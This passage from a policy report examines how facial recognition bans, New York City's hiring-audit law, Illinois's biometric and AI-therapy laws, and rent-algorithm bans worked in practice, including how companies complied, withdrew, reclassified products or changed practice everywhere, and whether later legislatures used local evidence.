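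The other 151 may have had little interest in facial recognition. Among those that had never considered it, the most common reason was a lack of money, with 67 mentions. Difficulty with the state's policy or reporting rules had only eight mentions. One department wrote, "We have access through partner agencies if the need should arise."

The Virginia State Police owned a facial recognition system until March 2024 but reported no use of it. Their *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* (2026) also lists no use for 2025. Without data, the Department of Criminal Justice Services made none of the recommendations legislators had requested on accuracy across racial groups, training and data storage. The legislature had set the reporting duty to end on July 1, 2026, and the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) lists the 2022 law among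 those expiring that year.

| | New Orleans, October 2022 to September 2023 | Massachusetts, September 2021 to September 2024 | Virginia, 2023 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 19, of which 15 led to a search | 65 | None reported, but three departments admitted use in a survey |
| Searches with a possible match | 6 | 20 | No data |
| Wrong matches | 3 | Not published | No data |
| Arrests | 1 | Not published | No data |
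| Race of the person searched for | 1 of 15 white, nearly all the others Black | Not published | No data |

Searches produced a possible match 40 percent of the time in New Orleans and 31 percent of the time in Massachusetts. Ng reports that New York City's rate was about 25 percent in 2019, with 2,510 possible matches from 9,850 requests. A higher rate may include more wrong matches, so it isn't necessarily better. New York's police did not disclose how many of their possible matches were wrong.

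### Whether oversight restrains surveillance

Evaluations of oversight ordinances have mostly examined whether cities follow procedure. Fidler (2020), in *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing*, used public documents to check on 14 local laws. Seven places were actively overseeing their police, four were inactive, and two had laws too new to judge. Fidler could not verify what had happened in Nashville. The inactive places tended to be smaller, and their police may not have bought anything that needed a review.

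The places counted as "active" were at very different stages. Santa Clara County, Oakland and Davis, all in California, had approved purchases or policies, demanded revisions and completed their annual reports. San Francisco counted as active because it had begun reporting, although its supervisors did not approve the first tools until ten months after Fidler wrote.

DeGroff and Cahn studied ordinances, meeting minutes and published reports. They found some real restraint in Oakland, where the city's privacy commission rejected reports that lacked detail. When the city council approved police drones in December 2020, it limited them to capabilities that the use policy allowed and barred the police from spending city money on them. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the second annual report ran to 62 pages and covered more than 40 technologies, but a council committee still had to ask for basic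 results, such as how many shots the gunshot detector ShotSpotter had reported, how many it had missed and how many arrests had followed.

New York City's POST Act of 2020 gives elected officials less power. It requires the police to publish use policies and reports on their surveillance tools, but the council cannot reject a tool. The police posted their first draft policies for public comment until February 25, 2021, but neither the public nor the council had a vote on them. When DeGroff and Cahn wrote that month, no public meetings on the drafts had been scheduled.

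Fidler concluded that most cities were following good laws and that other cities should adopt them. DeGroff and Cahn were also hopeful, but they warned that some places submit opaque or boilerplate answers and left open whether transparency reduces surveillance. A less hopeful view is that oversight legitimizes surveillance, because a council vote officially approves tools that police had bought quietly. Lawrence Dupre abandoned a disclosure rule for stores in Erie County because of a similar worry.

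San Francisco's experience gives this view some support. Its police kept using existing tools while policies for them awaited approval, and they could declare a tool effective in a few sentences. Oakland's limits on drones are harder to reconcile with this view. Testing the two views would require comparing how many tools police own, and how often they use them, in cities with and without an ordinance, which neither evaluation did. Counting approvals and reports can't replace that comparison, because a council that approves everything would look very active.

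### The minimum record for judging a ban

A city could learn much more about its ban from a few well-chosen numbers than from a 62-page report. Those numbers have to start at least a year before the ban and include searches that other agencies run.

| What to record | Why it matters | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Searches in the year before the ban | Gives the baseline for the diversion share | Some Massachusetts cities, if the registry's old logs name the requesting department |
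| Requests sent to other agencies | Shows how much police rely on others | New Orleans, for requests to the state fusion center, and San Francisco in part, since it reported four |
| Requests received from other agencies | Reveals requests that the sender did not log | Massachusetts State Police, by department |
| Offense | Shows whether police save borrowed searches for serious crimes | New Orleans and Massachusetts |
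| Possible match | Shows how often a search gives police a name | New Orleans and Massachusetts |
| Arrest | Connects the search to a result | New Orleans |
| Misidentification | Measures the harm that bans aim to prevent | New Orleans, when other evidence exposes the error |
| Neighboring agencies' logs, matched to the city's own | Tests whether the city's count is complete | No city so far, though Virginia's form has the case numbers needed |

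No place in the table has data for every row. New Orleans has the best data on outcomes but none from before its ban, and its reports left out Project NOLA. Massachusetts has data on who requested searches but not on what happened to the people the searches picked out.

Matching two sets of logs can also give an estimate of how many requests are missing from both. Suppose a city logs 20 requests to other agencies and its neighbors log 30 from the city, with 15 appearing in both. The neighbors recorded 15 of the 20 requests that the city logged, or 75 percent. If they also recorded 75 percent of the requests that the city failed to log, their 30 entries are 75 percent of all requests, so the total is 40. The two sets together contain 35 different requests, so about five are missing from both.

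The estimate will be too low if the same requests, such as informal phone calls, tend to be missing from both logs, but it would still improve on San Francisco's figures.

A city with a ban can require its own police to log every request and every result they receive, and to report zero when there are none, so that a missing report isn't mistaken for zero searches. It cannot require the next town's police to keep or share a log, but a state can. Massachusetts already requires police to document the searches they request. If Boston or Cambridge kept a log of results received from outside, the state could check it against its own table each year.

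## How companies responded to state and city AI laws

Companies have responded to state and city AI laws in four main ways. Some comply only in the place that passed the law, while others withdraw the product from that place. Some reclassify the product by changing it, or changing how they describe their use of it, so that the law no longer applies. A few change their practice everywhere. Police who are barred from using facial recognition can often get a search from an agency that the ban doesn't cover. Companies usually don't have that option, but they can decide what to sell, where to sell it and how to describe it.

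### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. It covers automated employment decision tools, which score, rank or sort candidates for jobs and promotions. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, a tool can be used only if an auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates receive notice.

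The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 has no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 if it publishes the result.

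The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore covers an employer that gives a software score 60 percent of the weight, but not one that uses the same software and gives its score 40 percent and an interview 60 percent. Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts for *Auditing Work* and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered their tools exempt.

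*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested what a job seeker could find. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The searches and follow-up emails to the employers turned up audits from 18 employers and notices from 13, and only 11 had posted both.

Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. Outsiders can't tell which employers use a covered tool, so the 14 could be anywhere from 5 percent to all of the employers the law covers. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An employer with no posted audit may not use hiring software, may have decided its software is exempt, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be breaking the law.

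Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. This is consistent with widespread reclassification, but the study doesn't report how many of the 23 used hiring software. One other employer said it had stopped using automated tools for New York City jobs but still used them elsewhere, which is a clear case of local withdrawal.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found more audits, collecting 116 in 44 reports by early November 2024. These audits covered about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report found that more than 98 percent use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap does not show how many companies violated it.

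The published audits probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold a poor audit. Wright and colleagues calculate that the maximum fine for a year-long violation is $547,500, while a discrimination lawsuit, in which the audit could be used as evidence, can cost far more.

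Missing data can also hide a low ratio. If 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, the ratio is 0.9. But suppose the audit left out 40 applicants whose sex the employer didn't record. If all 40 were women and only 4 advanced, the women's rate would fall to 49/140, or 0.35, and the ratio to 0.7. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing applicants, they found that the audited tools could often violate the four-fifths rule.

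Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same vendor. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) warns that the city's sample calculation appears to merge all the data, which obscures differences between employers and between jobs. A tool could then have a good average ratio and still do badly at one company. Tracking a single employer over time is also difficult, because some employers overwrite their old audits by posting new ones at the same web address.

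Michael Schulman, an employment lawyer, said he had heard of companies "just foregoing use of AI processes" because of the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Some of his clients feared that they would return to recruiting through alumni networks and word of mouth and reach fewer diverse candidates. This evidence is anecdotal, and no one has counted the employers that stopped using the tools. The law has produced a good deal of data about some tools, but whether it made hiring fairer is unknown, since employers don't have to publish audits of their human recruiters.

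### How the city enforced its hiring law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received few. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the work when the law passed. The testimony also mentions roundtables and guidance for businesses (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

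The New York State Comptroller reviewed enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The Comptroller's staff placed test calls to 311, the city's hotline, to report problems with hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department that enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

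The department had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. Because all 32 came from lists of companies that had already published audits, neither check could find an employer that used a covered tool and posted nothing.

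In its response, published with the audit in December 2025, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly and to bring in the city's technology office to help review audits. But it declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding unreported violations, both of which would have helped to identify the silent employers.

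The agency has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a larger budget, more staff and a new data analysis division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November. Levine's early priorities include pricing, subscriptions, worker protection and algorithmic decision-making, and WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. More staff could find more violations, but employers can still argue under the law's definition that a human decision carried more weight than the software.

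The city has also ordered a new study, but it won't fill the gap because it leaves out private employers. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a report on how the city's use of algorithmic tools affects its employees, including in hiring. The report is due three months after the study ends, but the law sets no deadline for the study.

### Features switched off in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 has had more visible effects on companies than New York's hiring law. It requires private companies to get people's consent before collecting biometric data such as face scans, and it lets those people sue. Facebook's $650 million settlement of a class action over its photo-tagging feature became final in February 2021, according to Snopes' *Did Texas Ban Instagram Filters?*. The amount is more than a thousand times the yearly maximum Wright and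 colleagues calculated for a violation in New York.

In May 2022 Meta turned off some augmented reality filters and avatars in Illinois and Texas. The Texas attorney general had sued the company that February under a law similar to Illinois's. Users saw a message that the features were "temporarily unavailable", according to Axios' *Meta to disable AR filters in Texas, Illinois* (2022). Meta denied that the filters used facial recognition or that either law covered them. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Disables Some Filters in Texas, Illinois Following Lawsuits* (2022), the company said it wanted to avoid "meritless and distracting litigation".

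If Meta was right that the laws allowed its filters, users lost a lawful feature. A list of withdrawn products therefore shows which legal risks companies chose to avoid, and it may overstate how much unlawful face scanning the laws stopped. Meta planned to end its withdrawal and told Biometric Update that it was working on a version that would ask users to opt in (*Meta temporarily cuts photo filters to sidestep biometric data privacy lawsuits*), which would let it offer the filters while complying with local laws.

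Amazon made a similar choice with Familiar Faces, a feature that lets its Ring doorbell cameras recognize regular visitors. The company said it would not offer the feature in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, according to Biometric Update's *The fight over Ring's new facial recognition feature*. EFF took the Illinois and Texas exclusions as a strong sign that the feature could not survive legal scrutiny in those states. Visitors have usually not agreed to a face scan, even if the camera's owner has.

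Portland shows that a city can affect what a company as large as Amazon sells. Its ban on private use covers places open to the public, such as shops, so it may not apply to a doorbell on a private house. Amazon may have judged that one city's customers were not worth a legal dispute. Smaller cities could probably get the same result for an optional feature, but a company would be less willing to withdraw its main product from a market.

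Residents of these places could still buy a doorbell camera that recognizes faces from another company, and a count of Ring's exclusions wouldn't show whether they did.

### Changes that reached beyond Illinois

The Illinois law also affected the sales of Clearview AI, a face search company, in other states. The ACLU and several other groups sued the company for collecting Illinois residents' faceprints without consent. On May 11, 2022, a court approved a settlement that permanently bars Clearview from giving most businesses and other private bodies access to its database anywhere in the United States, according to the ACLU's case summary.

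The rules are stricter within Illinois. Clearview may not give access to any private body there or to any state or local agency, including the police, for five years, according to the ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies*. The ban ends in 2027. Clearview must also keep an opt-out form for Illinois residents on its website.

The nationwide part of the settlement went well beyond what a city council could have achieved by banning its own police from using the service. But outside Illinois it left Clearview free to sell to police, the use most city bans target. Clearview called the outcome "a huge win", according to Biometric Update's *Clearview settles biometric data privacy lawsuit with ACLU*, and Security Management ran the headline *Settlement Would Restrict Database Sales, But Not Impact Clearview AI's Overall Business*. Both judgments are compatible with the ACLU's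 view that it won, because the groups wanted to end private sales and the company depended more on police. It is hard to say how much private use the settlement ended without knowing how many businesses lost access and whether they turned to another service.

Facebook may be a second case of nationwide change. In November 2021, nine months after its Illinois settlement became final, it announced that it would shut down its facial recognition program altogether. The timing suggests that the lawsuit under Illinois law contributed, but Facebook was also under pressure from critics and regulators elsewhere.

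Meta withdrew its filters from only two states but ended face recognition everywhere, perhaps because the two products differed in whose faces they processed. A filter works on the person using the app, and the company can switch it off by location. Photo tagging could scan an Illinois resident's face in a picture that a friend uploaded from Ohio. Clearview had the same problem on a larger scale because it collected pictures online without knowing where the people in them lived. A state law is more likely to change a product everywhere when the company can't easily separate that state's residents from everyone else.

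### Illinois's ban on AI therapy

In August 2025 Illinois became the first state to ban AI therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act forbids using AI for therapeutic decisions but lets licensed professionals use it for administrative and supporting work, according to the state licensing department's announcement, *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (IDFPR, 2025). AI may not talk directly with patients as a therapist or write their treatment plans.

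Ash, which its maker advertised as "the first AI designed for therapy", began blocking Illinois users, with a message that the state was still working out its policies and that "we've decided not to operate in Illinois" (AEI's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy*). Ash is the only product named in coverage of the law as having withdrawn, though others may have left without attracting attention.

A company can also stay by changing how it presents its product. The statute forbids anyone but a qualified professional to "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer therapy", but it exempts peer support and religious counseling, as the blogger levon003 (2025) notes in *An Illinois AI therapy ban*. Wellness apps such as Calm remain legal, The Express Tribune reported. A chatbot that offers "coaching" or "companionship" might therefore hold much the same conversations as one that offers therapy. Whether this would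 satisfy the state depends on how its regulators treat a product that provides therapy under another name. None of these accounts documents a company that relabeled a therapy product, so this response remains hypothetical.

General chatbots are the most likely substitute for Ash. Popular Science's *Illinois' ban on AI therapy won't stop people from asking chatbots* predicts that people will keep asking them for help, which is plausible because they are free, familiar and available at any hour. But the article does not measure what former Ash users did, and no published study seems to have followed them.

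Judging the ban requires knowing what people did after they lost access to the app. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people in Illinois used a therapy app before it left. If 6,000 turned to a general chatbot, 1,000 used a VPN to keep the app and 3,000 stopped asking AI for help, the ban would have stopped only 30 percent of them from using AI for this purpose. The 6,000 might be worse off if the general chatbot handled a crisis less well than the app, or better off if the app had encouraged them to put off seeing a human therapist. Some of the 3,000 might have found a therapist, while others might have found no one to help them.

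Researchers could get a first estimate by surveying people in Illinois and neighboring states, ideally repeating questions asked before August 2025 so they can compare the answers. Chatbot companies could produce a better estimate because they can usually tell which state a user is in. They could report whether the share of conversations about mental health rose more in Illinois than elsewhere after Ash left. Researchers similarly used Google searches for VPNs to study Italy's block on ChatGPT.

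### Bans on rent-setting software

Landlords use software from companies such as RealPage to decide what rent to charge and how many apartments to leave vacant. Critics object that the software can combine confidential data from competing landlords, which may let them raise rents together without speaking to each other.

San Francisco banned algorithmic rent-setting in October 2024. Its law covers algorithms that use "non-public competitor data" about rents or occupancy, according to the City of San Francisco's *Algorithmic devices that set rent are prohibited in San Francisco*. Philadelphia and Providence followed in 2025 and Minneapolis in March 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026). New York State's ban took effect on December 15, 2025.

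A vendor can take its software outside San Francisco's definition by giving it only public data, such as advertised rents. This reclassification achieves the law's purpose if sharing private data is what pushes rents up, but not if landlords can coordinate just as well by following the same program's advice. San Diego's ordinance also allows public data, and RealPage and other companies were still supplying landlords there in November 2025, according to GlobeSt's *Decoding San Diego's New Apartment Rent Algorithm Ordinance* (2025).

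RealPage has also challenged bans in court, which can stop a local experiment before it starts. In April 2025 it sued Berkeley, California, arguing that the city's ban was unconstitutional. City officials voted in June to pause the ban until March 2026 to avoid an expensive legal fight, according to Shelterforce's *Legislators Push Back Against Rent Setting Software* (2025). A researcher who used Berkeley's original start date would therefore treat the ban as in effect during months when it was paused. RealPage also sued over New York State's ban (Bloomberg Government's *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law*, 2025).

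No study seems to have measured how these bans affected rents. The Washington Examiner's *The tech ban driving up housing prices* (2026) reports that rents had risen 16.9 percent in a year in San Francisco and 7.3 percent in New York City, which both had bans. These figures can't show that the bans raised rents. San Francisco's ban was in force at both the start and end of that year, so the 16.9 percent figure compares two periods under the ban. New York's ban had applied for only about half of the year. The article doesn't compare either figure with rents in cities that had no ban.

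Research on the software itself is more advanced. *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026) reviews studies that link its use to higher rents, including one from the University of California, Berkeley. But studies of RealPage's 2017 purchase of a competing product, Lease Rent Options, found no market-wide rent increase that they could attribute directly to the merger. Even strong evidence that adopting the software raises rents would not show that a ban lowers them, because landlords who stop using it may keep charging the rents they learned tenants would pay.

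A good test would compare buildings that used the software before a ban with similar buildings that didn't, both in cities that banned it and in cities that didn't. The main obstacle is finding out which buildings used it, and the new laws may help. Philadelphia lets private plaintiffs seek three times their losses or $2,000 per violation, and Morgan Lewis lists early cases there and in Providence. Lawsuits like these could require landlords to disclose which software they used and what rents it recommended.

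### Why withdrawals are easier to see than informal requests

Ash's withdrawal from Illinois became public as soon as users saw its message, while Austin's face searches came to light only through records requests and confidential documents. A company that pulls a product usually tells its customers, who would otherwise think it was broken, and it may also want regulators and possible plaintiffs to know. Anyone in Illinois can check by opening the app. A detective who asks a friend in the next town to run a face search doesn't have these reasons to disclose it, and may have good reason not to write anything down.

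Some company responses are hard for outsiders to find. For example, an employer that decides its hiring software is exempt may record the decision only in a lawyer's memo.

| Response | Documented case | What outsiders can check | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply locally | Employers that posted hiring audits in New York City | The posted audit and notice | Unpublished audits, and whether hiring became fairer |
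| Withdraw locally | Ash, Meta's filters and Ring's Familiar Faces | Whether the product works in that place | What its former users do instead |
| Reclassify | Employers that told researchers New York City's law did not apply to them | Sometimes a statement on a website | How much weight the software really has |
| Change everywhere | Clearview's private sales | The court order and the company's terms | Whether former customers found another supplier |

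Withdrawals are visible because the seller makes them, but the seller can't see where its users go next. Ash's maker knows how many people in Illinois it turned away, but it can't track them to another company's chatbot. That company sees new conversations but may not know that a ban led to them. A police email asking for a search is much harder to find, but it can show that the restricted use continued and who took it over.

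## Whether later laws drew on local experience

A legislature deciding whether to copy, widen or repeal a restriction could use any of this evidence, from police emails to lists of products that companies withdrew. But lawmakers who made such decisions about facial recognition after 2019 mostly cited rising homicides, individual wrongful arrests, tests of the software, and bans passed elsewhere. Measured results from places under a ban rarely appear in accounts of the debates.

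Governments soon began reversing their bans. Biometric Update's *Tally of facial recognition bans being overturned keeps growing* counted 17 local bans in May 2022 and suggested that bans might have peaked. Virginia had just replaced its ban, and New Orleans was about to do the same.

### Virginia's one-year ban

Virginia banned local police from using facial recognition after the discovery that Norfolk's police had used Clearview AI without the knowledge of the mayor and most of the city council. Fairfax Connection's *Privacy Advocates Urge Veto* reports that Lashrecse Aird, then a state delegate, responded with a bill requiring police to have "exclusive control" over any such program. She called it a "de facto ban" because most agencies relied on Clearview. The law took effect in July 2021, with exemptions that Governor Ralph Northam had added for the state police and airports.

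According to Insurance Journal (2022), several lawmakers later said they had seen the ban as a temporary measure that gave the legislature a chance to evaluate the technology. They voted to lift it after eight months. Scott Surovell, the senator who sponsored the replacement, argued that courts could not cope if every search needed a warrant, because Fairfax County had used facial recognition more than 12,000 times before the ban. He also said police lineups had a 40 percent error rate and argued that the software was much more accurate.

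Opponents also relied on evidence from elsewhere. Delegate Cia Price described the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested after the software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. Others cited studies that found higher error rates for people of color, and the ACLU of Virginia pointed to localities across the country that had passed bans.

None of the arguments in these accounts describes policing in Virginia during the ban, although Fairfax County would have made an unusually good test. By Surovell's figure, the county had used the tool heavily, unlike many places with bans, and it lost access on a known date. The legislature could have asked how many robberies and assaults the county's detectives solved before and after that date. It would also have needed search logs from the state police, who could keep using their own system. Eight months is a short period for such a comparison,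 and the legislature did not wait longer.

The replacement passed the Senate 27 to 13 and the House 54 to 42, with bipartisan support in both. It requires software that scores at least 98 percent for accuracy across all demographic groups in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Lawmakers answered the concern about racial bias with laboratory results, which are easier to get than a count of wrongful arrests. Surovell's worry about the courts looks exaggerated in hindsight, because judges could easily have handled the warrants if use was as rare as the state's later reports and survey suggest.

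Industry lobbyists did cite a city's experience under a ban. The Security Industry Association's *U.S. States and Cities Rethinking Bans, Setting Rules for Law Enforcement Use* (2022) says that four months after a ban took effect in Portland, Oregon, the mayor begged the public and other agencies for help identifying people. The anecdote is weak evidence that the ban made identification harder, because police in cities without bans also ask the public for help, and nobody knows how many people a face search would have identified in Portland.

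### New Orleans's repeal

The New Orleans ban also followed a disclosure. In November 2020 The Lens, a local news site, reported that the city had used facial recognition despite years of denials, apparently without the police superintendent's knowledge. The council banned facial recognition and predictive policing software the next month (The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing and other surveillance* (2020)).

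By 2022 the debate was about crime. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) reported that homicides over the previous two years were 67 percent higher than in the two years before. Superintendent Shaun Ferguson called for repeal because "technology is needed to solve these crimes". Mayor LaToya Cantrell and the NOLA Coalition, a partnership of more than a hundred businesses and community groups, agreed. On July 21 the council lifted the ban for 39 listed crimes. The vote was 4 to 2 according to Insurance Journal (2022) and Verite News, though The Lens reported 5 to 2.

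The rise in homicides is poor evidence about the ban. The ban had been in force for only part of those two years, most large US cities had a similar spike, and the New Orleans police force had shrunk to its smallest size in decades. The ACLU of Louisiana, which opposed repeal, said the police and the sponsors had admitted having no evidence that it would reduce violence. In May, a coalition that included the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2022) had told the council that the banned tools had no demonstrated impact on crime. District attorney Jason Williams, who had helped write the ban as a council member, now told his former colleagues that facial recognition "could be an amazing tool".

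Council members JP Morrell and Lesli Harris, who opposed the repeal, proposed an amendment requiring a judge's approval for each use and regular reports on how well the technology worked. Eugene Green, the repeal's sponsor, replied that changes could come later. Two weeks later, the council voted 6 to 0 to require quarterly reports on requests and arrests. It dropped the proposed requirement for a judge's approval because the judges said they did not yet understand the technology well enough, according to The Lens' *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). The council therefore arranged to collect evidence only after it had decided on the repeal, which that evidence could have informed.

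When the first nine months of data showed no arrests, Andrew Tuozzolo, an aide to council member Helena Moreno, wrote that those who had called repeal the key to solving violent crime "were wrong". The council did not restore the ban. After Oliver Thomas, who had voted for repeal, withdrew his proposal for live facial recognition in August 2025, a spokesperson for his mayoral campaign told Axios that the proposal needed "further study on impacts". The campaign also cited legal questions about immigration enforcement, and a candidate has other reasons to drop a disputed proposal, so it is hard to tell how much the lack of evidence mattered.

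### Baltimore's unfinished study

Baltimore's council planned to learn from its moratorium on facial recognition. The ban would expire at the end of 2022 unless members extended it after a study, according to Security Today's *Baltimore Council Says No to Facial Recognition* (2021). The ban's sponsor, Kristerfer Burnett, wanted time to find out how people and agencies in the city were using the technology. In Route Fifty's *What One City Hopes to Learn by Pausing Use of Facial Recognition*, he describes a task force that would consider whether to write rules or make the ban permanent, for businesses as well as government.

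The pause could not show how policing works without facial recognition, because it barred the state-controlled police department only from acquiring new systems. The task force could still have studied shops, which had to stop using it.

In October 2022, about ten weeks before the moratorium ended, both sides brought other evidence to a council committee. WYPR's *Baltimore City Council pushes forward facial recognition tech regulation for police* (2022) reports that Burnett cited a new peer-reviewed study on race and arrests. His description matches a study by Johnson, Johnson and McCurdy, which examined cities that used facial recognition, not cities that had stopped using it. The police department wrote that being unable to buy better systems "could have detrimental effects on clearance rates". It had 14 months of its own clearance rates under the moratorium by then, but in WYPR's account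 it offered only the prediction.

The moratorium expired on December 31. Baltimore Beat's *Baltimore could see more surveillance as facial recognition technology moratorium ends* quotes Burnett as saying there was no "political will to maintain a permanent ban". It adds that the city had just passed 300 homicides for the eighth year in a row, which made it harder to argue against surveillance. Six of those years had ended before the moratorium began, so the homicide total was a poor test of the policy, as it had been in New Orleans.

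Voters had approved local control of the police that November, so a new ban might have covered the department for the first time. Burnett's 2023 bills proposed rules rather than a ban, including council approval for new surveillance tools and public reports on their use (The Baltimore Banner's *Proposals to curb facial recognition could test Baltimore authority over police*).

### San Francisco's Proposition E

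San Francisco voters loosened the city's surveillance ordinance in March 2024 by passing Proposition E with 54 percent of the vote, according to Xpress Magazine. The measure let police use new surveillance tools for up to a year before seeking approval, made public cameras and drones easier to deploy, and reduced the reports that officers must file after using force.

Mayor London Breed argued that the city's police should be able to "use 21st century technology" like any other department (Reason's *Proposition E Would Make It Easier for Police To Surveil San Francisco*). Chris Larsen, a technology billionaire who gave $250,000 to Breed's committee for Proposition E, told Mission Local (2024) that cameras would be a "force multiplier" for a short-staffed department. By January, supporters had raised more than $1 million, ten times as much as opponents. One opposing argument in Ballotpedia's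 *San Francisco, California, Proposition E* relied on police data showing that in late 2022 officers were 25 times more likely to use force on Black people than on white people. Those data covered police use of force, not the surveillance tools.

One argument for the measure drew on the city's experience with its ordinance. KQED's *Proposition E*, a voter guide, summarizes the case for a yes vote as freeing police from oversight that can cause delays. The ordinance did cause delays, but only for new tools. Voters had better evidence of how long approval took than of whether the delays had left crimes unsolved or the reviews had prevented any harm.

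San Francisco's police had acquired 98 drones under the new rules by March 2026. They credit the expansion of surveillance technology with a 30 percent fall in crime in 2025, but Matthew Guariglia of EFF points out that crime was falling nationally. The crime rate is not a test of surveillance policy if officials can use either a rise or a fall to justify more surveillance. New Orleans officials had cited rising crime as a reason to bring surveillance back, and San Francisco's police now cite falling crime as a reason to expand it.

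### From city bans to state law in Massachusetts

In Massachusetts, restrictions on facial recognition spread from cities to the state. The ACLU of Massachusetts began a campaign in June 2019 for both municipal bans and a state law. Somerville passed the first municipal ban that month, and Boston passed the fifth a year later. Late in 2020, legislators tried to require a warrant for most police searches, but Governor Charlie Baker refused to sign that section, according to CommonWealth Beacon's *Commission calls for limiting police use of facial recognition technology*. The compromise let police run searches with a court order, which required less than probable cause. It also created a commission to study further rules.

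This fits the snowball effect, helped by a group working at both the local and state levels. It is not evidence that legislators had learned how the bans worked, because Boston's ban was only six months old when the state law passed.

The commission had a better opportunity to learn from the local bans. Its 21 members included legislators, police chiefs, academics and defense lawyers, and they met eight times in 2021, when the oldest ban was about two years old. But the law required them to survey government use, review research on accuracy and consider a warrant requirement, not to study the bans' effects. The Special Commission to Evaluate Government Use of Facial Recognition Technology in the Commonwealth's *Final Report* (2022) describes the rules in eight municipalities without measuring their effects. Its only claim about results is in a footnote, which cites testimony by Digital Fourth,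 a group that had campaigned for the bans, that Cambridge, Somerville, Brookline and Boston had not "faced crime waves as a result". That would be true whether the bans had no effect or left a few dozen more cases unsolved.

The commission did gather its own evidence about use. It surveyed 357 local police departments, fewer than half of which (156) answered. Counting prosecutors and the state police, 131 of the 166 agencies that completed the survey neither used facial recognition nor planned to, and nine currently used it. Most of the current and former users that gave a number had run five searches or fewer. The commission concluded that stricter limits would "not unduly burden criminal investigations". This is convincing for departments that neither used the technology nor planned to, but less so for the two that had run more than 50 searches.

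A second survey asked 20 current and former users about individual searches, including whether each had helped identify a suspect and whether anyone had been wrongly stopped or arrested. Fourteen replied. Police in Acushnet described one search, which found no match. Another department said searches had helped, mainly in drug cases, but had no dates for them. The commission called it "alarming and problematic" that no respondent except the state police had standards for using the technology. The commission had too few records to compare results in places with and without bans, even if the law had required it to.

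The surveys were more useful on displacement. Departments reported using outside systems, including Clearview, the state's fusion center and one in Rhode Island. The commission recommended forbidding police to ask any third party, including a federal agency, for a search unless a statute allows it. It also recommended that only the state police run searches or request them from the FBI. The commission did not explicitly base these proposals on the surveys, but they would close routes that departments had reported using. Records of who runs searches for police can therefore help legislators decide how broad a rule to write, even if the records contain nothing about crime.

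Members also heard evidence from outside the state. Robert Williams testified about his arrest in Detroit. Two commissioners noted that New York's police had run 22,069 searches in three years with no reported false arrests, though that count would not include unreported ones. The final vote was 15 to 4 with two abstentions. The dissenters were two police chiefs, a district attorney and a professor.

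The Massachusetts legislature has not enacted the special commission's recommendations. NHPR's *Legislators, advocates again seek to tighten facial recognition tech. in Massachusetts* (2025) reported on a July 2025 hearing. The Senate bill, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to implement the recommendations of the special commission* (2025), was still in the Ways and Means Committee in late November 2026.

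Legislators now have better evidence on the burden of a warrant rule than the commission did. The state's 2024 table lists 45 search requests, so requiring a warrant for each would have meant fewer than one application a week across Massachusetts. The existing court-order rule may already discourage some requests, but the count of 45 is still more useful than Fairfax County's 12,000, which dates from before Virginia had any limits.

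### Other states that acted after their cities

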